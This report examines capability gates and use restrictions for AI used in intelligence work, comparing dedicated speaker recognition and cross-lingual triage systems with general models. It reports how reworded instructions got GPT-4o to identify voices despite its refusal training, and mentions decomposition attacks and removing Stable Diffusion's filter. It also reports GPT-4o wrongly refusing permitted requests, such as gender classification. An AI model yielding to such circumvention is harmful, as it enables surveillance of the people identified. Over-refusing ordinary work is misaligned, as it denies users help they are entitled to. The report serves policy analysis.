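# Access controls for single AI capabilities used in intelligence analysis

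## What intelligence analysts do and what a capability gate would restrict

Intelligence analysts turn raw information, such as intercepted calls, foreign documents and satellite images, into reports that help a government decide what to do. Most of that work used to need trained people such as linguists, imagery specialists and regional experts. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do parts of it, and anyone with an account can use them. Developers and governments therefore have to decide whether to restrict who gets a model at all, or to leave the model open and withhold single abilities, such as recognising a voice.

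The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides intelligence work into five steps. Officers first plan what they need to find out. They then collect information, openly from newspapers and broadcasts or secretly with listening devices, hidden cameras and satellites. Next they process it into readable form, such as a translated document or a written description of a satellite photo. In analysis, they work out how the pieces fit together, what is happening and what may come next. Finally, they report the findings to the policymaker who asked, a step the agency calls dissemination, and the policymaker may respond with more questions. *ai and expertise*, by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, reduces this work to two jobs, sensing the world and making sense of it.

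Sensing has outrun sense-making. A new satellite delivers pictures day and night with little extra labour, but an hour of telephone talk in Pashto takes a Pashto speaker roughly an hour to hear. CSIS's *The Collection Edge*, from a Washington think tank, puts the volume collected far beyond what analysts can process. Robert Cardillo, a former director of the agency that studies satellite imagery for the US government, recalled to Federal News Network that in his day an image either got a pair of human eyes or went unread into the library. In a speech that Breaking Defense published, he reckoned that working through the next twenty years of commercial satellite pictures by hand would take eight million analysts. (Federal News Network gives the agency's estimate as six million. Neither number is a staffing plan.)

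The FBI's translation backlog shows the shortage in more detail. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), found that between fiscal years 2001 and 2003 the bureau's audio collection in its main counterterrorism languages rose by 45 percent and its text collection by 566 percent. Over roughly the same period, the language budget more than tripled and the number of linguists rose from 883 to 1,214. Even so, about 30 percent of the roughly 1.68 million hours of counterterrorism and counterintelligence audio collected from October 2001 to the end of 2003 went unreviewed. Besides translating, the linguists decided which conversations mattered and had to catch code words used by people who suspected a wiretap.

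Money alone could not fix this quickly, because vetting eliminated more than 90 percent of the applicants the FBI processed for work as contract linguists, and those who passed waited about 13 months. The bureau's recording systems also ran short of storage and sometimes deleted audio before anyone had heard it. The FBI objected that its own statistics were too rough for an exact count, and the inspector general agreed that some of the unheard material might be worthless. But the problem persisted. In *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, the department's inspector general, Glenn Fine (2010), told Congress that the number of linguists had fallen from 1,338 in March 2005 to 1,298 in September 2008, that hiring a contract linguist now took about 19 months, and that the FBI had met its hiring target in only 2 of 14 critical languages in fiscal year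 2008. He and the bureau still disagreed about the size of the counterterrorism audio backlog. The raw data showed nearly 47,000 hours, while the FBI's figure after cleaning up the data was 4,770. Fine thought the actual number was between the two.

Agencies now look to AI to ease analysts' workload. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) argue in *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal, that there is now more data than the traditional intelligence cycle was designed to handle. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* adds that buyouts and early retirements under the Trump administration have reduced the number of experienced analysts. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, said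 jobs that take days or weeks will go "much faster" with AI.

The shortage of analysts frustrates an agency, but it also protects the people the agency listens to, because a state that records every call but can follow only a few has to choose its targets. Software that listens and reads much faster than analysts can weakens that protection, whether the state is investigating a bomb plot or monitoring its critics.

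### Three capabilities

Speaker identification means identifying who is speaking from the sound of their voice. A meeting-transcription service can use it to label each line with the speaker's name, and a security service can use it to find one dissident in thousands of tapped calls. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) lists voice recognition among the technologies that the Chinese government has used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

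Cross-lingual document triage means searching, ranking and summarising documents in languages the analyst does not read, to decide which deserve attention. An aid organisation could use it to search thousands of messages from flood victims for people who need a doctor, and a police ministry could use the same capability to find which of a minority's seized letters criticise the government.

Pattern-of-life inference means working out a person's routines, places and contacts from data such as locations, calls and posts. Transport planners do something similar when they study where commuters start and end their day. Someone tracking a dissident can use the same kind of data to learn where that person sleeps and who visits them.

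Each of these capabilities is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that AI is also dual-use in another sense, since people can modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, but concede that the idea is contentious and political. It is more contentious in intelligence than in, say, chemistry, because hardly anyone defends making nerve gas, while many people defend tapping a suspected bomber's phone. Governments that jail journalists tend to describe them, too, as security threats.

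### Three levels of control

Suppose a user uploads a month of phone location records to a general-purpose model and asks where each phone is at night and during the workday. The company that runs the model could stop this request in three ways.

The developer could refuse the user any access to the model, and governments can require this. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying. Refusing all access is simple, but it blocks unrelated requests, such as translations and spreadsheets, along with the location request.

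The company could instead build a capability gate, a control that withholds one capability from some users but lets them use the rest of the model. With a gate on pattern-of-life inference, anyone can open an account and have letters translated, but the location request goes through only for users the company has cleared. Google's cloud service for analysing images was an early case. According to Shevlane, its face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use it.

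The company could instead impose a use restriction, which limits the purposes for which people may use the model, whatever capability is involved. Anyone could then make the location request, but the terms would forbid, for example, tracking people for their politics. OpenAI had rules of this sort for GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020. Shevlane reports that it treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. A use restriction can cover cases that a gate misses. A ministry that uses the model to translate letters so it can find their dissident authors breaks the rule against political tracking, but a gate on pattern-of-life inference would not restrict the translation.

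One of Shevlane's examples shows how much the last two approaches can differ. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, which would also take the knowledge away from medical students, or it could keep the knowledge in the model and refuse users who want diagnoses. Not all writers draw the line in the same place. Anderljung and Hazell's "usage restrictions" include filters that block a category of output regardless of why the user wants it, which is closer to a capability gate. The controls are easiest to enforce when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives users remote access, an arrangement Shevlane calls structured access.

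The same location request can pass one control and fail another, depending on who sends it:

| Who sends the request | Access to the whole model | Gate on pattern-of-life inference | Rule against political tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city transport planner with an ordinary account | Passes | Fails, for lack of clearance | Passes |
| A cleared security contractor looking for protest organisers | Passes | Passes | Fails, if anyone finds out |
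| A cleared epidemiologist in a country the company may not serve | Fails | Would pass | Would pass |

The contractor is the difficult case because a gate can check a credential but not the user's purpose, and the wording of the request is identical in all three rows. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a question from biology. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to build a virus that evades the immune system. Users can invent any explanation they type into the chat, so a system that relies on the text alone will refuse some honest people and serve some dishonest ones.

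### Five questions for judging a gate

Anderljung and Hazell give the closest thing to a published test of when such restrictions make sense. They generally prefer to limit the harm from misuse, or to punish it afterwards, because restricting a capability is often blunt. They think it warranted when those other measures fall short, when the potential harm is high, and when someone can aim the restriction well. They also express the balance, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, as a product of ratios:

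$$\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}} \times \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}} \times \frac{\text{effect on a caught misuse}}{\text{effect on a caught use}}$$

The product of the four ratios is the harm prevented divided by the value destroyed, so a result above one favours the restriction. In an invented example, there is one misuse for every thousand legitimate uses, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, so the first two ratios multiply to 0.5. A gate stops 80 percent of the misuses and mistakenly blocks 4 percent of the legitimate uses, which gives a third ratio of 20. If everyone it blocks gives up, the last ratio is 1 and the result is 10, a strong case for the gate. If the blocked misusers instead switch to another model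 that serves them four-fifths as well, while the blocked legitimate users have no alternative, the last ratio drops to 0.2 and the result to 2.

A company rarely knows how many of its customers are misusers, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what information is needed. For a gate on a single capability, that means answering five questions.

1. Can a developer separate the capability from the rest of the model? The obstacle is entanglement, the overlap between two capabilities that makes it hard to remove one without harming the other. Microsoft researchers ran into a crude version of this with a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive. As Shevlane tells it, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then had either no chatbot at all or, once they had found substitute code online, the whole chatbot, offensive answers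 included.

2. Does the model give uplift? Uplift is what a user can achieve with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, uses the word more narrowly, for the added risk compared with existing technology such as web search. A lot hangs on the comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but warns against relying on that alone: each release may look only slightly worse than the last while the total risk keeps climbing. The user matters as well. A large intelligence service may already own specialist software for all three tasks, and a provincial police force may have none. Pattern-of-life inference is also of little use to anyone who does not hold the location records in the first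 place.

3. Can the company tell legitimate users apart from the rest? For dangerous biology, Wybitul proposes to rely on existing biosafety certificates. It is less obvious what document would do the same job for surveillance, where the person with the official badge may be the one to worry about.

4. Does the gate hold? Users may get round it by breaking a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, a trick known as a decomposition attack. They may also tamper with the software if they have a copy. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code switched off the safety filter. The same worry applies to any open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters people can download and run without the developer's involvement.

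5. What does the gate cost everyone else? Wybitul estimates that even a clumsy gate on every question about pathogens would inconvenience only 0.85 percent of queries. Translation and transcription are much more ordinary requests, so a gate that caught them by accident could affect far more people. Checking users has a price of its own, since it ties real names to requests. Wybitul lists surveillance among the risks of such a system, which is an uncomfortable side effect for a gate whose purpose is to limit surveillance.

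## Identifying a speaker by voice

Speaker identification relies on speaker recognition software, which banks also use to check callers. Speech recognition, by contrast, turns what anyone says into text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2024), has tested speaker recognition since 1996. A restriction on speaker recognition in a general model has to be judged against this older software, because a user whom the chatbot refuses can use it instead.

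### From a recording to a decision

An analyst may have a short recording of a known suspect and want to know whether the suspect is speaking in a newly intercepted call.

A digital recording is a series of sound-pressure values, typically 16,000 a second, or 8,000 on an ordinary phone line. The software first cuts both recordings into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. These measurements reflect the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, and habits such as accent and pace, but they also reflect the words spoken, the microphone and background noise such as traffic.

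A neural network then reduces the slices to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. In one method, described in *TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the network produces 1,280 numbers for each slice, takes the average and spread of each number over the whole recording, and compresses the resulting 2,560 values to 256. Averaging over time reduces the influence of particular words and keeps the list the same length for any recording.

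Developers train the network to make useful embeddings using recordings of people whose identities they know. Li and colleagues used clips of 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a public collection, and trained the network to identify which of them was talking. They made the task harder by adding 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the angle between a clip's embedding and the direction representing the correct speaker, so the network has to group each person's clips tightly together. After training, a developer can discard the part that chooses among the 5,994 people and keep the part that makes embeddings, which also works on people who were not in the training data. A security service therefore needs only a recording of its target and does not have to train anything.

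To compare two recordings, the software calculates a similarity score from their embeddings, $x$ and $y$. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and drops as they diverge. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.4, and the software reports a match whenever the score is higher. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 percent chance that the two speakers are the same person.

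Engineers use this comparison for three tasks. Verification compares a recording with one claimed identity, as when a bank checks that a caller is the account holder. Identification compares a recording with many stored voices to find out whose it is. This amounts to repeating verification for each stored voice, except that the speaker may not be among them, so the software must also be able to return no match. Diarisation works out who spoke when. It groups stretches of speech that have similar embeddings and labels them Speaker A and Speaker B, without naming the speakers.

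Diarisation, which anyone who transcribes meetings needs, is very close to identification. OpenAI's developer guide *Speech to text* describes a transcription service that accepts up to four named reference clips of 2 to 10 seconds each. The service then puts those names on the matching parts of the transcript, so it identifies speakers from a list of up to four. OpenAI has deprecated the service and plans to shut it down on 26 February 2027.

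### False accepts and misses

The software can wrongly match recordings of two different people (a false accept) or fail to match two recordings of the same person (a miss).

$$\text{false accept rate}=\frac{\text{different-speaker pairs accepted}}{\text{all different-speaker pairs}}\qquad \text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{same-speaker pairs rejected}}{\text{all same-speaker pairs}}$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the miss rate. To compare systems by a single number, researchers move the threshold until the two rates are the same and call that shared rate the equal error rate. A lower rate is better, and random guessing gives 50 percent.

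The usual benchmark is VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 clips of 1,251 celebrities, mostly from YouTube interviews. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early statistical method called the i-vector had an equal error rate of 8.8 percent on the original test list. ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network from 2020, reduced the rate to 0.8 percent.

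### Searching a million voices

An error rate below 1 percent is good enough for many one-to-one checks. It is much less impressive in a large search. Suppose a service has a recording of one wanted person and compares it with a million stored voices, at a false accept rate of 0.1 percent:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

The search returns about 1,000 false matches and at most one correct match, since the wanted person may not be in the collection. Each match therefore has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, even though the software correctly rejects 99.9 percent of different-speaker pairs. This base-rate problem arises because almost every comparison involves the wrong person, so even rare errors far outnumber the one possible correct match.

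The service could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more matches. How many more depends on how the scores are spread. We can make a rough estimate with a simple model in which the scores of same-speaker pairs and different-speaker pairs follow bell curves of the same width, and the equal error rate is 1 percent.

| False accept rate | False matches among a million voices | Chance of missing the wanted person |
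|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 35% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 54% |

The service can get down to one false match only if it misses its target more than half the time. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, particularly at the extremes, so the figures in the bottom rows are approximate.

A search that returns a thousand false matches can still be useful. If each clip lasts a minute, an analyst can listen to a thousand of them in about 17 hours, while the full million would take more than eight years of full-time work. For an agency with an audio backlog like the FBI's, saving this time is most of the appeal. Analysts can also narrow the search beforehand. If they know the call came from a particular town and only 500 of the stored voices belong to people there, they should expect 0.5 false matches instead of 1,000. The danger is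 greatest when an intelligence service does not check the matches, because it then has a thousand innocent people on its list of suspects.

### Dedicated systems

NIST held its latest speaker recognition evaluation, SRE24, in 2024. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, report that 11 teams from 26 sites took part. The task was to detect a given person in audio, video or both. The evaluation included conditions that an eavesdropper also has to cope with: shorter test recordings than before, several people in some of them, and reference ("enrolment") recordings of varying length.

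Systems that combined face and voice did significantly better than systems that used only one of them, and unrestricted training data also brought significant gains. The amount of reference speech mattered less than the organisers had expected. Some systems did better with three 10-second samples than with three 60-second samples, so a person can become searchable from little recorded audio. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined the audio results for the effects of language, type of recording and multiple speakers.

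A team can enter such an evaluation with free software. *CL-UZH submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2025) describes an entry that used Kaldi, an open toolkit, to build an embedding system from scratch for the part of the contest with fixed training data. The team used a pretrained model for the open part. SpeechBrain, another free toolkit, offers a trained ECAPA-TDNN for download. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025) reports that this model has an equal error rate of 0.90 percent on the original VoxCeleb1 list. The US government lists voice-print equipment for export control, and Microsoft required customers to apply for its speaker recognition service, but anyone can download SpeechBrain without approval from either.

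Celebrity interviews are fairly easy test material. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ECAPA-TDNN on pairs of recordings chosen to be difficult. In half the pairs, both recordings were of the same speaker, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The model was right 94.7 percent of the time when the difficulty was the recording device, 88.3 percent when it was distance from the microphone, and 78.8 percent on clips of Chinese celebrities that lasted less than two seconds. A search of a million short, noisy calls would therefore be much less accurate than the table above suggests.

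### General models on the same task

Older voice assistants transcribed speech, then passed the text to a language model. Audio language models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, process the sound itself, so they could in principle use the voice as well as the words to identify a speaker. Researchers have run several of these models on tests designed for dedicated speaker-recognition systems.

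Thebaud and colleagues played each model pairs of clips from VoxCeleb1. They asked it to describe both speakers' gender, accent and way of talking, to say whether the speakers were the same, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100, which they used as the similarity score. Li and colleagues worked with open-weight models, so they could instead compare the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". The table gives some of the results on the original VoxCeleb1 list and what each error rate would mean in a search of a million voices.

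| System | Equal error rate | False matches among a million voices at that rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.89% | about 9,000 | Thebaud and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (audio version) | 22.62% | about 226,000 | Thebaud and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untuned | 32.03% | about 320,000 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13% | about 451,000 | Thebaud and colleagues |

The free dedicated system is about 25 times better than the best general model at identifying a speaker by voice. Under the bell-curve model, a system with GPT-4o's error rate, set to a false accept rate of 0.1 percent, would miss the wanted person about 94 percent of the time.

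The general models seem to rely on coarse features. GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen named the speaker's gender correctly in more than 90 percent of the cases where they named one, which helps a lot when the two clips come from a man and a woman. VoxCeleb1 also has a hard list with no such pairs, and on that list GPT-4o's error rate rose to 38.91 percent. (ECAPA-TDNN scored 0.96 percent there. That may flatter it, since the public SpeechBrain version trained on VoxCeleb1 as well as VoxCeleb2.)

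Part of the weakness could come from the method, because no model used more than 16 different confidence values, which makes it hard to set a good threshold. But Li and colleagues did not depend on stated confidence, and their three untuned models did no better. They also calculated a cost that assumes only one pair in a hundred is a true match, so the false accept rate counts 99 times as much as the miss rate. All three models scored 1.000, the same as a program that always answers "No".

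Other tests had similar results. Ren and colleagues found that Kimi-Audio, an open model, was correct about 74 percent of the time on clips longer than six seconds but only about 53 percent of the time when the recording device was the difficulty. The general models' best result comes from *SpeakerSleuth*, in which Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) altered the voice in one of a speaker's turns in a dialogue and asked 12 models whether the voice was consistent throughout. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.7 percent, about level with the best dedicated method at 64.9 percent. The dedicated methods need a preset threshold, and in this test they were heavily biased towards one answer or the other.

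Lee and colleagues also asked which of three clips matched the speaker, a task that needs no threshold. The best dedicated method chose correctly 99.2 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.5 percent and GPT-4o 40.7 percent. The models did worse when given the other speakers' lines as text. They then failed to detect even a change from a man's voice to a woman's if the conversation made sense.

None of these tests included GPT-Live, the voice models that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, so the newest systems may do better.

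Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also train it for the task. Li and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate from 32.03 to 4.37 percent by training about 14 million added parameters on two graphics processors. The improvement carried over only partly to recordings of Chinese celebrities, where the error rate was 16.74 percent. Ren and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio in a similar way. It then did better than ECAPA-TDNN on clips under two seconds, with 80.9 percent accuracy against 78.8, but still did worse in nearly every other condition.

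Thebaud and colleagues fed ECAPA-TDNN's embeddings into TinyLLaMA, a very small language model. The combination reached 1.87 percent, and 3.57 percent when they trained it on just 12.4 hours of speech. Specialising can also damage the general model. *Cryfish* (2025) trained one version of another audio language model on speaker verification alone, and that version stopped responding to the wording of its instructions. Its accuracy was still well below ECAPA-TDNN's.

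General models do not meaningfully improve a user's ability to match one voice with another. The dedicated software is free and far more accurate, and a user skilled enough to retrain a language model can install it. A general model might still help by recognising some famous people without a reference recording, although such recordings are easy to find, or by combining a voice with what the speaker says. It can also write the code that a small police force needs to get SpeechBrain running. A gate on voice matching would not block requests for that code, because they are ordinary programming questions.

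### Refusing to name a voice

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when a user asks it to identify someone from their voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, cites privacy and surveillance risks. The model may still name a speaker if the content of the recording explicitly identifies them, and it may name the source of a famous quotation. For example, it should answer Abraham Lincoln if an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", but it should refuse to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence.

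| | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly refuses to identify a voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correctly answers a permitted request | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The training raised both rates in the table, GPT-4o's correct refusals and its correct answers, so the model got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If it had only refused more often, correct answers would have fallen, just as a stricter threshold reduces false accepts but increases misses. This is encouraging for separating a single capability, because the user may ask "Who is this?" in both cases, and the right response depends on whether the answer would come from the words or the voice. But the released model still wrongly refused 17 percent of the permitted requests in OpenAI's test.

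The exceptions also limit what the gate can prevent. People on the phone often say their own names or each other's, and GPT-4o is allowed to use those names to identify speakers. A security service that transcribes a dissident's calls can learn a good deal about who is speaking without voice matching.

More seriously, the training taught GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers but did not remove its ability to do so. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on clips of 12 public figures from videos that appeared after the model's training data ended. It excluded every clip whose transcript alone gave the speaker away. Fairly simple changes to the instructions cut GPT-4o's refusals to between 1.5 and 16.1 percent of requests, depending on the person. When it answered, it was right every time about Donald Trump, 72 percent of the time about Kamala Harris and 11.5 percent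 of the time about the poet Ocean Vuong. OpenAI's figure of 0.98 therefore does not hold when users try to get around the rule. The experiment did not test private citizens, whose voices GPT-4o has probably never encountered, so it does not show that the model could identify them.

A user who already has a labelled recording of a dissident can also avoid asking for a name, and ask only whether a second recording has the same voice. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o this question in *SEA-SpeechBench*, using clips in Southeast Asian languages. It refused 89.5 percent of the time and was right every time it answered. But when Thebaud and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the two voices before comparing them, it failed to give a usable answer in only 0.05 percent of trials. The two requests are essentially the same, but the recordings differed, and possibly the version of the model,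 so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

At the same time, GPT-4o has refused much less sensitive questions, which is an example of entanglement. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), its audio versions would not classify speakers by gender and answered that they could not perform speaker classification. In *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues asked 13 models to infer personal traits from voices, and GPT-4o refused 54 percent of the questions about accent. OpenAI's policy was for GPT-4o to answer accent questions with a hedge such as "they sound like they have a British accent".

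Most other models tested have little or no such gate. Gemini 3 Flash gave Thebaud and colleagues a usable answer in more than 99 percent of trials. In the *HearSay* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about 1 percent of the questions about gender, and the nine models that Wang and colleagues class as open-source refused 0.6 percent on average. Those questions concern traits, not identity, but the low refusal rates suggest that few developers have trained their models to treat a voice as private.

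OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists speaker identification among the risks its testers probed, and reports that follow-up rounds of testing confirmed the safeguards for the problems they had found. It gives no refusal rate for voice identification, so nobody outside the company can compare GPT-Live with the 0.98 refusal rate reported two years earlier.

He and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard for many products, based on the security principle that a system should get only the information it needs. If a product only has to act on what people say, the company can transcribe the speech first and give the language model only the text. The model has no voice to recognise, however the user words the request. Transcription also removes tone, laughter and any indication of how many people are in the room, so the method won't work for products that depend on them.

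## Sorting documents across languages

Once software has transcribed a phone call, an analyst can search the transcript along with letters, news stories and social media posts. When the analyst does not read the language, this is called cross-lingual document triage. General models are part of the best systems available for triage, whereas they were poor substitutes for dedicated software at matching voices. A gate on triage would therefore take more away from the user than a gate on voice matching.

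### From a chain of programs to one model

Until a few years ago, triage needed a chain of separate programs:

1. Language detection labels each file so that it goes to the right program.
2. Speech recognition turns recordings into text, and optical character recognition does the same for scanned pages.
3. Machine translation turns the text into English, or turns the analyst's English query into the foreign language.
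4. Retrieval looks for documents that match the query, for example because they contain the same words.
5. Ranking puts the likeliest documents at the top.
6. Summarisation gives the analyst a few lines of English about each one.

A multilingual language model can do most of this in one step. An analyst can give it a Persian article, ask in English whether the article mentions a weapons shipment, and get an English answer without a full translation.

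Having the model read a million documents for every query would be slow and wasteful, so large systems keep a fast search stage. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, much as speaker recognition software does with voices, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The system picks out the documents closest to the query, and a language model then reads these and puts them in order, a step called reranking. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in searching Chinese, Persian and Russian news, part of a long-running series of search evaluations at NIST. All the top-scoring systems ended with a language model as reranker, and the best one for Russian used only the original articles, without translation.

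### Where errors enter

When programs run in a chain, mistakes made by one carry over to the next. Suppose that four steps in a row each preserve a suspect's name 90 percent of the time, independently of one another. The name remains after all four steps in about 66 percent of the documents that mention it ($0.9^4$), so a search for the name misses about a third of those documents, however good the ranking is.

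Errors in language detection, the first step, can do the most damage because no query can find a document that was left out of the collection. The organisers of the 2024 contest discovered that a language detection fault had excluded about 4.5 million news stories from their collection, although limits on the collection's size would have excluded many of them anyway. Small faults in later steps also matter. Speech transcripts often lack punctuation, so a program has to guess where sentences end. According to *Subtitles to Segmentation* (2020), better guesses raised a search score for Lithuanian recordings by up to 0.125, on a scale with a maximum of 1, although the usual measure of translation quality did not improve.

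Names cause trouble when the two languages use different scripts. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so the same man may appear in English files as both Mohammed and Muhammad. *ParsTranslit* (2025) tested software that converts Persian between Tajikistan's Cyrillic letters and Iran's Arabic-based ones, and every model did worst on names. When the languages share an alphabet, the software can often copy the name. In *Towards English* (2026), a model translating English legal texts into Mizo, a north-east Indian language written in Latin letters, exactly reproduced 814 of 842 names, dates and similar items and dropped 13. A dropped name is worse for an analyst than a misspelled one, because a search for similar spellings won't find it.

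Models have trouble with dialect mainly when they have to write it, which matters less to analysts because they mostly need to read. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, found that most models could translate dialectal Arabic into good English, but many wrote formal Arabic when asked for a dialect. Some of the test sentences may have been in the models' training data, but *Alexandria* (2026) reports the same pattern with a new dataset, and reports that the dialects of north-west Africa were the hardest for all models.

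Slang and code words are harder, because a translation can be correct word for word and still miss the intended meaning. If two plotters call a bombing "the wedding", an accurate translation will still say "the wedding". Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) provide some evidence on unstated meaning in *M-GATE*. They had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences that left something implicit averaged 0.62, against 0.79 for plain control sentences.

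Using one model for everything removes the hand-offs between programs, but it can make the remaining errors harder to notice, because readers can spot a garbled translation more easily than a fluent error. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Their accuracy was 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, but the answers still read fluently.

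### IARPA MATERIAL

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tried to build the whole chain for languages in which it had few linguists and little data. The web page for its programme, *Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)*, gives the goal as "monolingual triage of multilingual datasets". An analyst would type an English query such as "air attack", and the system would search foreign-language text and speech. It would return the relevant items, each with a short English summary showing why it was relevant.

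The programme began in October 2017 and was to last 47 months. IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022) lists nine languages: Tagalog, Swahili, Somali, Lithuanian, Bulgarian, Pashto, Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. Groups from Raytheon BBN, Columbia University, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Southern California led the work. In the last phase, the organisers aimed to supply only about 50 hours of audio and at most 800,000 words of translated sentences per language for training, according to NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2021).

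Schwartz, Makhoul and colleagues (2020), in *What Set of Documents to Present to an Analyst?*, explain how an agency would use the results. An English speaker reads the summaries and discards what looks irrelevant, and a scarce bilingual analyst then reads everything that remains. Someone searching the web can stop at the first good page, but this analyst wants every relevant document and also pays for each irrelevant one with time. The programme therefore scored each query as follows:

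$$\text{score}=1-\left(\frac{\text{relevant documents missed}}{\text{all relevant documents}}+\beta\times\frac{\text{irrelevant documents returned}}{\text{all irrelevant documents}}\right)$$

The average over all queries is the Actual Query Weighted Value, or AQWV. A query with no relevant documents counts only towards the false alarm part. A perfect system scores 1, a system that returns nothing scores 0, and one that returns many irrelevant documents can score below 0. The weight $\beta$ sets how much false alarms count. NIST set $\beta$ to 40 for search in the last phase and set a target score of 0.6.

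As an example, take a collection of 10,000 documents of which 20 are relevant. The system can use a strict, medium or loose threshold for returning a document:

| Threshold | Documents returned | Relevant ones among them | Miss rate | 40 × false alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 40 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Loose | 140 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

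The medium threshold scores best. The loose one finds three more relevant documents, but the analyst has to read 97 more irrelevant ones. The penalty is 0.05 for each relevant document missed and about 0.004 for each irrelevant one returned, so one miss is as bad as returning 12 or 13 irrelevant documents.

The choice of $\beta$ reflects a judgement about the analyst's time. NIST's *The Official Original Derivation of AQWV* defines it as

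$$\beta=\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a correct find}}\times\left(\frac{1}{\text{share of documents that are relevant}}-1\right)$$

In the example, 0.2 percent of the documents are relevant, so the second factor is 499, and a $\beta$ of 40 means that a false alarm subtracts 8 percent of what a correct find adds to the score. NIST fixed $\beta$ in advance, using an estimate of the share of relevant documents, so that scores from different years would be comparable. An agency could not simply reuse the same value for a much larger collection, because among a million documents a system could return 2,500 irrelevant ones and lose only 0.1 points.

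Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ranked Lists*, give the final-phase search scores of three teams, including their own. The best ones were:

| Language | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.842 | 0.719 |
| Kazakh | 0.825 | 0.742 |
| Georgian | 0.850 | 0.795 |

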